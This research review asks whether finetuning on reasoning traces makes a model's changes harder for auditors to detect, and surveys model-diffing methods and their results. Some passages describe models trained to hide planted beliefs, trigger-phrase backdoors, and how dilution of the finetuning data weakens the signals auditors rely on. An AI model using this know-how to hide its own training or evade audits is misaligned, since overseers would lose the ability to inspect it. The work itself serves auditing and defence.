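# Whether finetuning on reasoning traces makes a model's changes harder to detect

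## What the claim says and how a finetuned model is audited

Finetuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions, examples of a company's house style, or false facts that a researcher wants to implant. The finetuned model is usually released without that dataset, so a customer who downloads it or a regulator who has to approve it may need to work out from the model itself what it was trained on. One method is model diffing, which compares the finetuned model with its reference model (the same model before finetuning). This often works surprisingly well on models finetuned on narrow datasets, but it may work less well when the training examples contain written-out reasoning.

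The claim is that an auditor will have more trouble working out what a model learned from after trace finetuning than after plain finetuning, because trace finetuning leaves a more diffuse change. Trace finetuning means training on examples that contain a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text between a question and its final answer. Plain finetuning means training on documents or bare answers. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of models, such as two copies of one small model trained on the same yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One copy sees each question followed by only "yes" or "no", while the other sees the question, some reasoning, and then a stock line that begins "The final answer is". The auditor gets both copies and the original model, but no data, and must say what each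 copy learned from.

This claim is a hypothesis with little direct evidence. The only direct test is a small comparison by Brzozowski and colleagues, who audited models taught the same tasks with and without reasoning traces. All the other evidence is indirect.

### How finetuning changes a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

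A model's layers turn its input into logits. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. The list after a given layer is called the residual activation. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for each vocabulary token, and a closer match gives a higher logit. A direction in activation space can therefore correspond to a handful of words, so an auditor can sometimes translate the difference between two models' activations into words.

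Supervised finetuning shows the model a prompt *x* and a target text *y*, and adjusts the weights (the model's stored numbers) to make the target more likely. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model with weights θ, and the sum runs over the *T* tokens of the target, each predicted from the prompt and the target tokens before it. With a bare "yes" the sum has about one term. With a trace it can have thousands; according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), training set-ups typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The final answer then makes up a sliver of what the model practises. (Brzozowski and colleagues counted the tokens of the question in the loss as well,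 so both of their copies also practised writing the questions.)

Trace finetuning differs from the reinforcement learning that many reasoning models also go through. In trace finetuning, the model copies existing reasoning, usually the output of a larger model. In reinforcement learning, as *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt receives a single number as its reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Trace finetuning can add far more information to the weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised learning provides an amount of information proportional to the number of tokens, while a common kind of reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per attempt. At that rate, one of its runs, with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, provides 320,000 bits in total.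 These estimates come from information theory and nobody measured the bits, but they are reason enough to check whether a result about reinforcement learning holds for trace finetuning before applying it there.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheap way to finetune, and Brzozowski and colleagues used it throughout. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and learns a small addition:

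$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

*B* and *A* are thin matrices and γ is a constant. The inner dimension shared by *B* and *A* is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can use. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters on a model with 8 billion. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full finetuning on small and medium reasoning datasets, but falls behind when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity.

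### Why traces might hide a change, or expose it

The argument for the claim depends on overfitting. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, and could often identify a finetune's subject from activations on unrelated text. They suspect that this signal comes from a form of overfitting. If every training example shares some meaning, the model can lower its loss by encoding that meaning on every input.

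In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations from 1 to 5, once on the scores alone and once on scores with written explanations. The error on held-out conversations often began to rise after the first pass through the data when the model was trained on scores alone, but it stayed flat when explanations were included. So explanations reduce overfitting, and because an auditor looks for signs of overfitting, there should be less to find after finetuning on reasoning traces.

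The argument is reasonable, but each step is weakly supported. Shah and colleagues measured overfitting to the scores, but a model could stop overfitting to the scores and still overfit to the subject, and nobody audited those models. Reasoning may not be what causes the benefit, since jumbled words taken from the explanations also beat no explanation on most of their tests, though real explanations did better still. Some of the benefit seems to come from having more varied text to predict.

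There is also an argument that traces make the changes easier to detect. A trace adds text about the same subject, so if supervised learning takes in information in proportion to tokens, a model finetuned on worked causal problems has learned from far more text about causes and probabilities than one trained only to answer "yes" or "no". That gives the auditor more to find. Traces also add constant features, such as a closing formula repeated in every example, and the overfitting account predicts that an auditor will pick these up.

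### What an auditor can compare

An auditor who can only read the models' text sends the same prompts to both models and compares the replies. This finds only the differences that those prompts bring out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators are often limited to querying a model and reading its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought.

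Next-token probabilities show shifts too small to change the reply. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reference model's logit for a token from the finetuned model's logit for the same token in the same context. If a model finetuned on documents about cake gives "cake" a slightly higher score in the middle of a news story, the subtraction shows the increase even if the model never writes the word there. The method needs scores from both models, so it fails where a provider reveals scores for only the few most likely tokens or for none. Brzozowski and colleagues note the same limitation in their own probability-based method.

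An auditor can do the same subtraction one step earlier, on activations at a chosen layer and position, or on the weights, without running any text. The weights in principle contain everything the finetuning did, but they are hard to read in practice. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained copies of a very small model to write code that sent web requests to the wrong host when given a secret trigger phrase. A second language model then read a one-page summary of each copy's weight change. It caught 40 of 47 backdoored models when the finetuning had changed all the weights of the transformer layers, and 0 of 48 when it had used LoRA. Given a list of the tokens that each LoRA copy made more likely on six ordinary tasks, the same second model caught 41 of the 48. Its failure with the LoRA weight summaries is evidence against that kind of summary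 more than against using weights in general. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an extra adapter that lets a finetuned model answer questions about its own weight change, such as which topic it was trained on.

An auditor with access to the training data can mostly determine what the model was trained on, but the data alone doesn't show what the model learned from it.

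The usual labels for these kinds of access are unreliable, so it's safer to state what the auditor can access. Brzozowski and colleagues call access to logits "grey-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals, while Charnock and colleagues use it for limited access to internals, including hidden activations.

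More access doesn't steadily improve detection either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to spot lies in the replies of four large models. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and access to hidden layers made them slightly worse on one of those kinds. Lie detection is a different task from model diffing, so these numbers don't carry over, but the difficulty with unfamiliar cases probably does. A detector tuned on plain finetunes may fail on trace finetunes simply because they are unfamiliar,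 and that failure would look just like a diffuse change.

### Four meanings of "diffuse"

"Diffuse" can refer to at least four things, and each has its own measurement.

An auditor can compute the difference between the models at every token position in a text and check whether most of it occurs at a few positions. A change might appear only where the model is about to give an answer, or it might appear weakly at every position.

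*Activation directions.* The difference between two activations is a vector in a high-dimensional space. An auditor can collect these vectors from many contexts and measure how many directions are needed to account for them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) breaks the difference between a base model and its reasoning-trained version into learned features, and traces one habit, hesitating in the middle of a solution, to about 2.5% of them, which is fairly concentrated. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that such a model mainly learns when to use skills it already had. A rule that coordinates many skills may not be separable into single directions.

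One way to measure how spread out an update is would be to count how many weights moved and how far. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which no weight moved by even 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights, and calls the result "a diffuse field of tiny shifts". An update can look spread out by this measure but concentrated when measured by the number of directions it uses, since a rank-1 LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix along a single direction. For training with explanations, Shah and colleagues compared the LoRA weights of their two kinds of model and found differences in every type of matrix, usually largest in the attention query matrices. These differences measure how far apart the two finetunes are, so they don't show which one is more spread out.

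*Behaviours.* Run a wide set of tests and see whether the finetuning altered one habit or many unrelated ones.

A change can be concentrated in one of these senses and diffuse in another. Suppose a shipping firm finetunes a model on its manuals, and the only effect is to add the same small vector, which slightly favors nautical words, to the activations at every token of every text. This change is as concentrated as possible in activation directions, because it lies along a single one, and as diffuse as possible over token positions, because it affects them all equally. An auditor who averages activation differences will find it immediately, because the average of many identical vectors is that same vector. An auditor who reads ordinary replies may see nothing if the change is too weak to affect which words the model produces.

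Whether a more diffuse change is harder to detect depends on what "diffuse" means and how the model is audited, so the claim must specify both before anyone can test it. Averaging vectors across contexts can miss a change if they point in different directions and cancel out. But a change spread over many behaviours is, if anything, easier to find with random prompts than a change confined to one.

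### Subject, format and behaviour

It also needs a stated target, because "what was this model taught?" can be answered with the subject of the data, its format, or the resulting behaviour. The subject might be cake baking, and the format might be encyclopedia entries, multiple-choice questions, or questions followed by reasoning. The behaviour is whatever the model now does differently, such as telling people to bake at 450 degrees.

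An audit can recover one of these and miss the others. Kocher and colleagues sorted the boosted tokens of a model finetuned on false facts about cakes and code comments. They got a cluster about baking, a cluster about programming, and a cluster made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The third cluster reflects only format, so an auditor who had only that cluster would know almost nothing about the subject.

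Behaviour can be the hardest of the three to detect. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* describes a small model that refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 samples before a round of reinforcement learning, but complied in about 1 of 100 samples afterwards. An auditor would not guess this change from the subject of the training data, and would most likely miss it after trying the request only a few times.

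For trace finetuning, the format includes reasoning, which complicates grading. Brzozowski and colleagues gave descriptions of their trace-trained models top marks only if they mentioned the reasoning, but had no such requirement for the bare-answer models. An auditor could therefore name the subject equally well for both copies and still score lower on the one trained with traces.

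## Why narrow finetuning shows up in activations, and what dilution does

Most of the evidence that activations easily reveal what a narrowly finetuned model was trained on comes from Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens (ADL). An auditor can use ADL to discover that a model was trained on cake recipes by comparing its activations with the base model's on the openings of random web pages.

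### From activations to words

The auditor runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and records the residual activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. Subtracting the reference model's activation from the finetuned model's gives one difference vector for each text and position. The auditor then averages over the texts, separately for each position *j*:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{ref}}_{j}(x_n)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

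That leaves five long lists of numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader until something translates them.

Patchscope is one way to translate the average activation difference into words. The auditor gives the finetuned model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, where the model's activation is replaced with a scaled copy of the average difference. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce the words that the vector represents. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". The example words in the prompt also affect the output, so Minder and colleagues used three different sets of them and kept only the tokens that ranked high in all three.

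The other approach is steering. The auditor adds the average difference to the activations at every token while the finetuned model answers an ordinary request, using the highest strength that keeps the text coherent. This exaggerates whatever the difference encodes. When the researchers asked the steered financial-advice model for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

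Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice in one area, which also made them misbehave in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six played a guessing game while hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

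An agent built on GPT-5 received the Patchscope tokens and the steered replies, and could send a few more prompts to both models. It then had to describe the finetuning. Another language model, given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary replies and could chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
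|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

The gap between ADL and chat is large, but a score of 2 is easy to reach. For the false-fact models, it requires only the rough topic, so an agent that wrote "something about baking" would pass without naming any false fact. Fewer than a third of the descriptions reached a 4. ADL is therefore good at finding the subject of a finetune but much worse at finding the specific claims or behaviors the model learned.

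The result seems to depend mostly on the evidence the agent receives, not on how capable the agent is. With a weaker GPT-5 variant that doesn't reason before it answers, the ADL agent identified the broad objective for 97% of the organisms in a single run, while the chat-only agent with 50 prompts fell to 12%.

The signal doesn't depend on LoRA either, although most of the 33 organisms used it and its low rank might have forced the change into a single readable direction. Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three sets of false facts with full finetuning, and the signal was slightly stronger.

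The researchers also compared the narrowly finetuned chat models with the original base models, which had only learned to predict text. This comparison was harder because the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades on the false-fact models did not change significantly. If a model went through general reasoning training and then a narrow finetune, the narrow finetune would probably still be detectable, though the researchers did not test this.

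### A constant shift

Minder and colleagues' overfitting account would explain why the signal appears on unrelated text. If every training document is about cake, a model lowers its loss by encoding cake on every input. Doing this on a news story would worsen its predictions, but the training data contains no news stories, so nothing corrects it. The model ends up adding a constant shift to its activations on any text.

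This makes two predictions. Removing the shift should hurt the model on its finetuning data and help it on ordinary text. To check, the researchers ran both models side by side and replaced one component of the finetuned model's activation with the reference model's:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^{2}}$$

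The matrix *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. The new activation therefore matches the reference model along that direction and the finetuned model in all others. If the loss goes up after the replacement, the finetuned model was using that direction to predict the text.

On the finetuning data, the loss went up for all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it went down for a Qwen model and a Llama model, as predicted, but went up slightly for Gemma 3 1B, about as much as it did for unrelated directions. The researchers think Gemma had moved so far from its reference that swapping in old activations along any direction disrupts it. That's plausible, but the second prediction still has clear support from only two models.

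A further experiment suggests that the shift is hard to prevent by changing the training. The researchers finetuned three models again while deleting the five average-difference directions from the middle layer at every step, so that training couldn't use them there. Substantial bias remained in all three models, and the agent's grades dropped for only one. One possible explanation is that training pushes the model so strongly to encode the shared subject that it does so in another way when these directions are removed.

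*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines how finetuned models come to apply what they learned far outside their training examples. The researchers collected the vectors that a LoRA adapter adds to the activations, extracted the main direction, and steered with that single vector instead of using the adapter. At early layers, this matched the adapter's performance, though with higher variance and worse generalization. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single vector extracted in the same way captured the full trained behaviour in every setting tested. So a constant shift can account for much of what a narrow LoRA finetune does, though the worse generalization in the first paper suggests that it doesn't always account for everything.

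*Delta-Crosscoder* adds evidence from a method that learns a shared dictionary of directions for both models, rather than relying on a plain average, and gives extra weight to the directions that differ between them. On the same four kinds of organism, the method isolated directions that cause the finetuned behaviour. All of this evidence comes from narrow finetunes, so it doesn't show how common such shifts are elsewhere.

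### What averaging keeps and what it loses

An invented example shows why ADL picks up a constant shift so easily. Say that finetuning changes the activation on a text *x* by

$$\delta(x) = a\,u + \varepsilon(x)$$

where *u* is a fixed direction of length 1, and ε(*x*) is a part of length 1 that depends on the text and points in an unrelated direction each time. If *a* is 0.05, the constant part is a twentieth as long as the rest, and an auditor who looks at a single text has no hope of seeing it. Averaging leaves the constant part untouched, while the other parts mostly cancel:

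$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\varepsilon(x_n) \right\rVert \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.01 \quad \text{for } N = 10{,}000$$

After averaging, the constant part is five times as long as what remains of everything else. (Real texts resemble one another, so the leftover would be larger than 0.01 in practice.)

The same averaging makes a change harder for the auditor to detect when it appears in only a few texts. Suppose that finetuning adds a shift of size 1, always in the same direction, but only on texts that contain a worked argument, and that one web text in 1,000 contains one. The shift then adds only 0.001 to the average, a tenth of the leftover noise, so the auditor would miss it even though it is twenty times as strong as the constant shift on the texts where it occurs.

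ADL is at an even greater disadvantage because it uses only the first five tokens of each text, before any argument has developed. Minder and colleagues checked positions up to the 128th and found that later ones generally carry less information about the finetune, but those positions were also in web text. If trace finetuning mainly changes what a model does halfway through a problem, such as whether it goes back to check a step, that change may never enter the average. If the changes differ from step to step, their vectors could cancel out even when the auditor averages over reasoning.

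This is the strongest argument that traces make a finetune harder to detect. An auditor could partly solve this problem by running both models on worked solutions and averaging at comparable points, but would first have to suspect that the change is there.

But trace finetuning also produces constant features that an auditor can detect. Kocher and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, using output scores instead of activations. The training most consistently boosted tokens such as "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright".

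So a model trained on traces can show obvious signs of that training, even on text that has nothing to do with reasoning. But from "Hmm" an auditor can only infer that the model learned to reason aloud, not what the reasoning was about. Trace finetuning may make the format of the data easier to detect and the subject harder, and a single detection score wouldn't separate the two.

### What happens when the data is diluted

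If the shift persists because nothing in training corrects it, adding unrelated text to the training data should correct it. Minder and colleagues tested this by finetuning three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 synthetic documents about false facts, mixed with 4,000 to 80,000 samples of web text (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2). They measured how well each model had absorbed the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judged which of two accounts of the world was more likely.

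Even the smallest addition weakened the signal considerably. At 1:1, the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, the steered text was about as far from the finetuning data as ordinary replies were, although the Qwen model still produced some relevant Patchscope tokens.

Diluting the finetuning data at 1:0.1 reduced the signal in Llama 3.2 1B to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much weaker in the other two models. The researchers also tried training one model on fewer documents, with no web text added, and this too reduced both the signal and how well the model learned the false facts.

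An audit can fail partly because the model learned less from finetuning, which may explain some of the lost signal in the Llama case. If trace finetuning left a weaker signal than plain finetuning, the same explanation would be possible, and the only way to test it would be to measure how much each model learned.

The emergent-misalignment models show more clearly that a change in training data can make the subject of a finetune harder to identify while leaving the behaviour nearly as bad. Adding unrelated chat data to the harmful advice weakened the signal, though the agent with ADL still scored higher than the best chat-only agent had. The misaligned behaviour persisted, and its frequency depended far more on the kind of advice (financial was worst and medical mildest) than on whether the data was mixed.

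There is also evidence that dilution weakens the shift as well as hiding it. Minder and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment on the models trained at 1:2. Restoring the reference model's activations along the average difference raised the loss on finetuning data by roughly half as much as before, even though the diluted models had trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the reference model, which should make any replacement more disruptive.

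Reasoning traces may not dilute a dataset the way web text does, because a trace is about the same subject as its question. A trace on a causal problem keeps mentioning causes, so it does little to discourage a constant shift towards causal vocabulary. But a good part of any trace consists of sentences like "let me check that again", which could come from a trace on any subject, and a constant push towards causal words would be slightly wrong at each of those tokens. The constant-shift account alone doesn't predict which effect is larger. It does suggest that the amount of training text unrelated to the subject matters more than whether the text contains reasoning.

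### Broad finetuning leaves much less

The extreme case of dilution is a finetune with no single subject, such as ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues used ADL to compare the base and chat versions of three public models and found no clear difference from their baselines, in sharp contrast to the cake models. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B that yielded seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis", which might or might not come from chat data. Because the companies behind these models haven't released the training data, the researchers used a public chat dataset instead, and they could have missed a signal specific to the real data.

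Moderately broad finetunes give intermediate results. Three versions of a small vision model, trained to interpret biomedical images, food images and satellite images, showed almost no relevant tokens, and steering had only a small effect. The agent could still sometimes work out the subject from the ADL results alone, and did clearly better than the chat-only agent did with 50 prompts. Letting the ADL agent send five prompts made it worse. It often had the right idea at first and then got sidetracked, partly because it could only send text to a model trained on images.

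The breadth of the training data can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning traces. Well-known reasoning models were trained on large collections of problems on many subjects, while model organisms are usually trained on a single subject. If an auditor finds nothing readable in the activations of the reasoning models and plenty in those of the model organisms, the difference in breadth is enough to explain the result, even if the traces have no effect. A fair comparison has to use the same narrow task with and without traces, and keep everything else the same.

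### Counting tokens instead of averaging activations

ADL's failure on diluted models says little about whether another method would fail. Diff Mining, the logit-based method of Kocher and colleagues, starts from the rise in the logit of a token *v* after a text *x*:

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

In each context, the auditor lists the *K* tokens whose logits rose most, and then counts how many lists each token appears in:

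$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

*S* is the list for the *t*-th position of the *n*-th text. The suggested settings are lists of 100 tokens for the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts in total. The result is the set of tokens with the highest counts.

The signal was steady in a model finetuned on false facts about cake. The logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits don't change, a rise of that size takes a token's probability from one in a million to about 19 in a million, which is still far too low for the token to show up in the model's replies. By comparison, the logit for "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, rose in about two thirds of the contexts, by 0.67 on average.

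Kocher and colleagues got noisy or empty results on their model organisms when they took a plain mean or median of the logit differences instead of counting. With a mean, a few contexts with huge jumps can push an irrelevant token up the ranking, whereas each context adds at most one to a count. Counting how often each token's logit rose by any amount also gave promising results.

Diff Mining beat ADL at every mixing ratio, from undiluted data to 1:2. It surfaced a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given those tokens described the finetune better. Kocher and colleagues argue that ADL needs a prominent signal, while Diff Mining can use small shifts among very unlikely tokens.

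However, the comparison covers only one family of models, Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake facts. Its version of ADL translates the average difference with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the vector. Minder and colleagues had found the logit lens weaker than Patchscope. They had also found that the share of relevant tokens grows towards the last layer, so part of Diff Mining's advantage may come from reading the model at its output instead of halfway through. Even with these limitations, the comparison shows that diluted models can be readable with one method when another method fails.

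Dilution can also have detectable effects of its own. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing in more web text often boosted pornographic tokens. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed these tokens and that further training on raw web text brought them back.

### Fifty-two planted beliefs

A harder test was an auditing game in which teams of researchers had to discover what was wrong with a model. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide these beliefs. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

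Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. In a single pass over ordinary web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. These included "Chocolate" and, from another belief, the programming language "Kotlin". "AI" ranked first, which fits the theme that all the beliefs share.

These tokens are more useful as leads than as findings. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but none of the tokens reveal the planted belief, which was that reward models penalize a specific feature of Kotlin code. The researchers also knew the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would have to pick out "chocolate" from a ranking that also contains "for", "in", "to" and several digits. Even so, a short list of odd words is a much better starting point than nothing.

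The method surfaced different words depending on the text the models read. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which match a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. School maths problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which match a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Some changes show up mainly in the right context, and an auditor can look for them by varying the text. This is encouraging for detecting trace finetuning, because worked solutions would be an obvious choice of text for an auditor who suspects that a model has learned a new way to reason. It's an open question whether worked solutions would reveal more of the change than web pages do.

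### Other tools, other blind spots

Some newer methods describe activation differences in sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses two models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Given the difference between a finetuned model's activations and those of its reference, the describing model named the secret word for most of the guessing-game organisms.

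The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so the difference at those positions is the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can therefore see a constant shift there about as directly as possible. The method did less well on emergent misalignment, where it beat an audit based on chat alone but did worse than the best existing diffing methods.

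Both ADL and Diff Mining depend on the finetune having some effect on how the model processes ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing weights can reveal hidden behaviours that have almost no such effect. Methods that generate text from the difference between two models' output probabilities, such as the Contrastive Decoding Diffing that Brzozowski and colleagues used, have different strengths. If ADL reveals less about a model trained on reasoning traces, the change may still be easy to detect by counting tokens, feeding the model different text or examining its weights.

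## The same reasoning tasks taught with and without traces

In the only direct test of the claim, Brzozowski and colleagues finetuned ten copies of a small Llama model on questions about cause and time, five of them with traces, and had a language model work out what each copy had been trained on. Across the four single datasets, the language model's answers averaged 5.0 out of 5 for copies trained without traces and 4.0 for copies trained with them. Most of this drop, and so most of the apparent support for the claim, could come from the harder marking scheme used for the trace-trained copies.

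### How Contrastive Decoding Diffing works

The main auditing method in this experiment was Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which makes the finetuned model write text that exaggerates whatever the finetuning changed. It uses only the next-token probabilities of the model before and after finetuning, not its weights or activations.

A chat model normally gets its input in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. CDD leaves out these markers, so the model continues a document instead of answering a user. The document starts with one of five openings that carry almost no information: "The", "In", "A", "It", or nothing. These openings don't set a topic, as a question about history would, so a model trained on documents about cake can drift towards writing about cake.

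Both models then read the text so far, and each candidate *v* for the next token gets a score:

$$s(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \beta\log p_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

Each token's score is its log-probability in the finetuned model, plus β times the amount by which finetuning raised it. When β is 0, this is ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. When β is 1, the default, a token's chance of being sampled is proportional to its squared finetuned probability divided by its reference probability.

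Suppose the finetuned model gives "cake" a 10% probability and "house" 30% after the word "The", while the reference model gives them 1% and 30%. Ordinary sampling produces "house" three times as often as "cake". With β at 1, "cake" gets a weight of 0.1²/0.01 = 1 and "house" gets 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3, so "cake" comes up more than three times as often as "house".

However, dividing by a small probability can exaggerate a chance difference. A token that went from 0.01% to 1% would also get a weight of 1, and a large vocabulary can contain many such flukes. CDD therefore discards every token whose probability is below a fraction α of the most likely token's. The default α is 0.1, so in this example CDD discards every token below 3%.

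The cutoff keeps the text coherent but also removes faint signals. When Brzozowski and colleagues raised α to 0.5, grades for their largest model fell below 2 at every value of β. Kocher and colleagues describe a related weakness of amplified sampling, which is that if the revealing tokens are very unlikely to begin with, an auditor may need so much amplification to bring them out that the text stops making sense. So if trace finetuning slightly boosted a great many tokens, CDD could miss the change even where a method that counts tokens would detect it.

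Brzozowski and colleagues first tested CDD on false facts that other researchers had planted with synthetic documents. They audited 20 models, made by training each of four original models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five sets of facts. A language model was given 50 samples from each finetuned model and described the training data. The grading was stricter than in Minder and colleagues' tests, because a 4 required at least two specific facts. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, and on all 20 when a different language model wrote the descriptions. CDD recovered the drug's name, the committee's 12 to 0 vote and the claimed 37% benefit from a model trained on false documents about a drug approval. ADL, which uses averaged activation differences, revealed only the general area of medicine and regulation. CDD took about 17 seconds on the smaller models, compared with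 48 minutes for ADL.

Amplification accounts for only part of this success. With β at 0 and the usual cutoff, letting the small 1-billion-parameter Gemma model continue a nearly empty document still revealed a lot, with an average score of 3.71, compared with 4.31 with amplification. The gap was much larger for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 1.82 without amplification and 3.49 with it.

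How often something appears in the samples doesn't reliably indicate how often it appeared in training. The model that wrote the synthetic documents invented an expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared in 56% of the drug documents and 48% of the samples from models trained on them. She appeared in only 0.5% of the cake documents, yet 49% of the samples from models trained on those documents named her. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the cake documents were produced differently, but couldn't confirm it. An auditor who sees few reasoning traces in CDD samples therefore can't conclude that the training data contained few of them.

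### Ten models

For the comparison with traces, Brzozowski and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B and four existing sets of reasoning questions. CLadder has yes-or-no questions, each about a small imaginary world in which, for example, smoking affects tar deposits, which in turn affect lung cancer. Some of these worlds use nonsense names such as "pexu" and "hwax". Each COPA question gives an everyday event and two options, and the task is to choose which option was the event's cause or its effect. TRAM has multiple-choice questions about time, such as how long an interval lasts.

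*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of questions designed so that a model couldn't answer them from general knowledge. Each question lists which of several variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether some causal statement must be true. A program generated all of the more than 200,000 questions from templates, so together they use only 65 different words.

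Each of the four datasets yielded two finetuned models, and a mixture of all four yielded two more. In each pair, one model learned from bare labels such as "yes" or "0" and the other from labels with reasoning before them. All ten models were trained with rank-64 LoRA on every linear layer, for one pass through the data, with loss on the entire text, including the question.

A language model then wrote one description of each finetune from the CDD results and another from the ADL results. A grader marked each description three times:

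| Dataset | CDD, plain | CDD, traces | ADL, plain | ADL, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| COPA | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| TRAM | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Mixture | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With CDD, the trace-trained models scored lower than those trained without traces on three of the single datasets, the same on COPA, and higher on the mixture (5 versus 4). With ADL, the trace-trained models scored slightly higher on average.

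The ADL result is weak evidence against the claim, because a method that already scores between 1 and 2 can hardly get worse. Grades this low mostly separate wrong guesses from vague ones. After seeing tokens such as "Syndrome" and "strict", the agent with ADL concluded that the plain CLadder model had learned to certify people for disability benefits. For the trace-trained mixture, it described planning and scheduling data and still got a 2.

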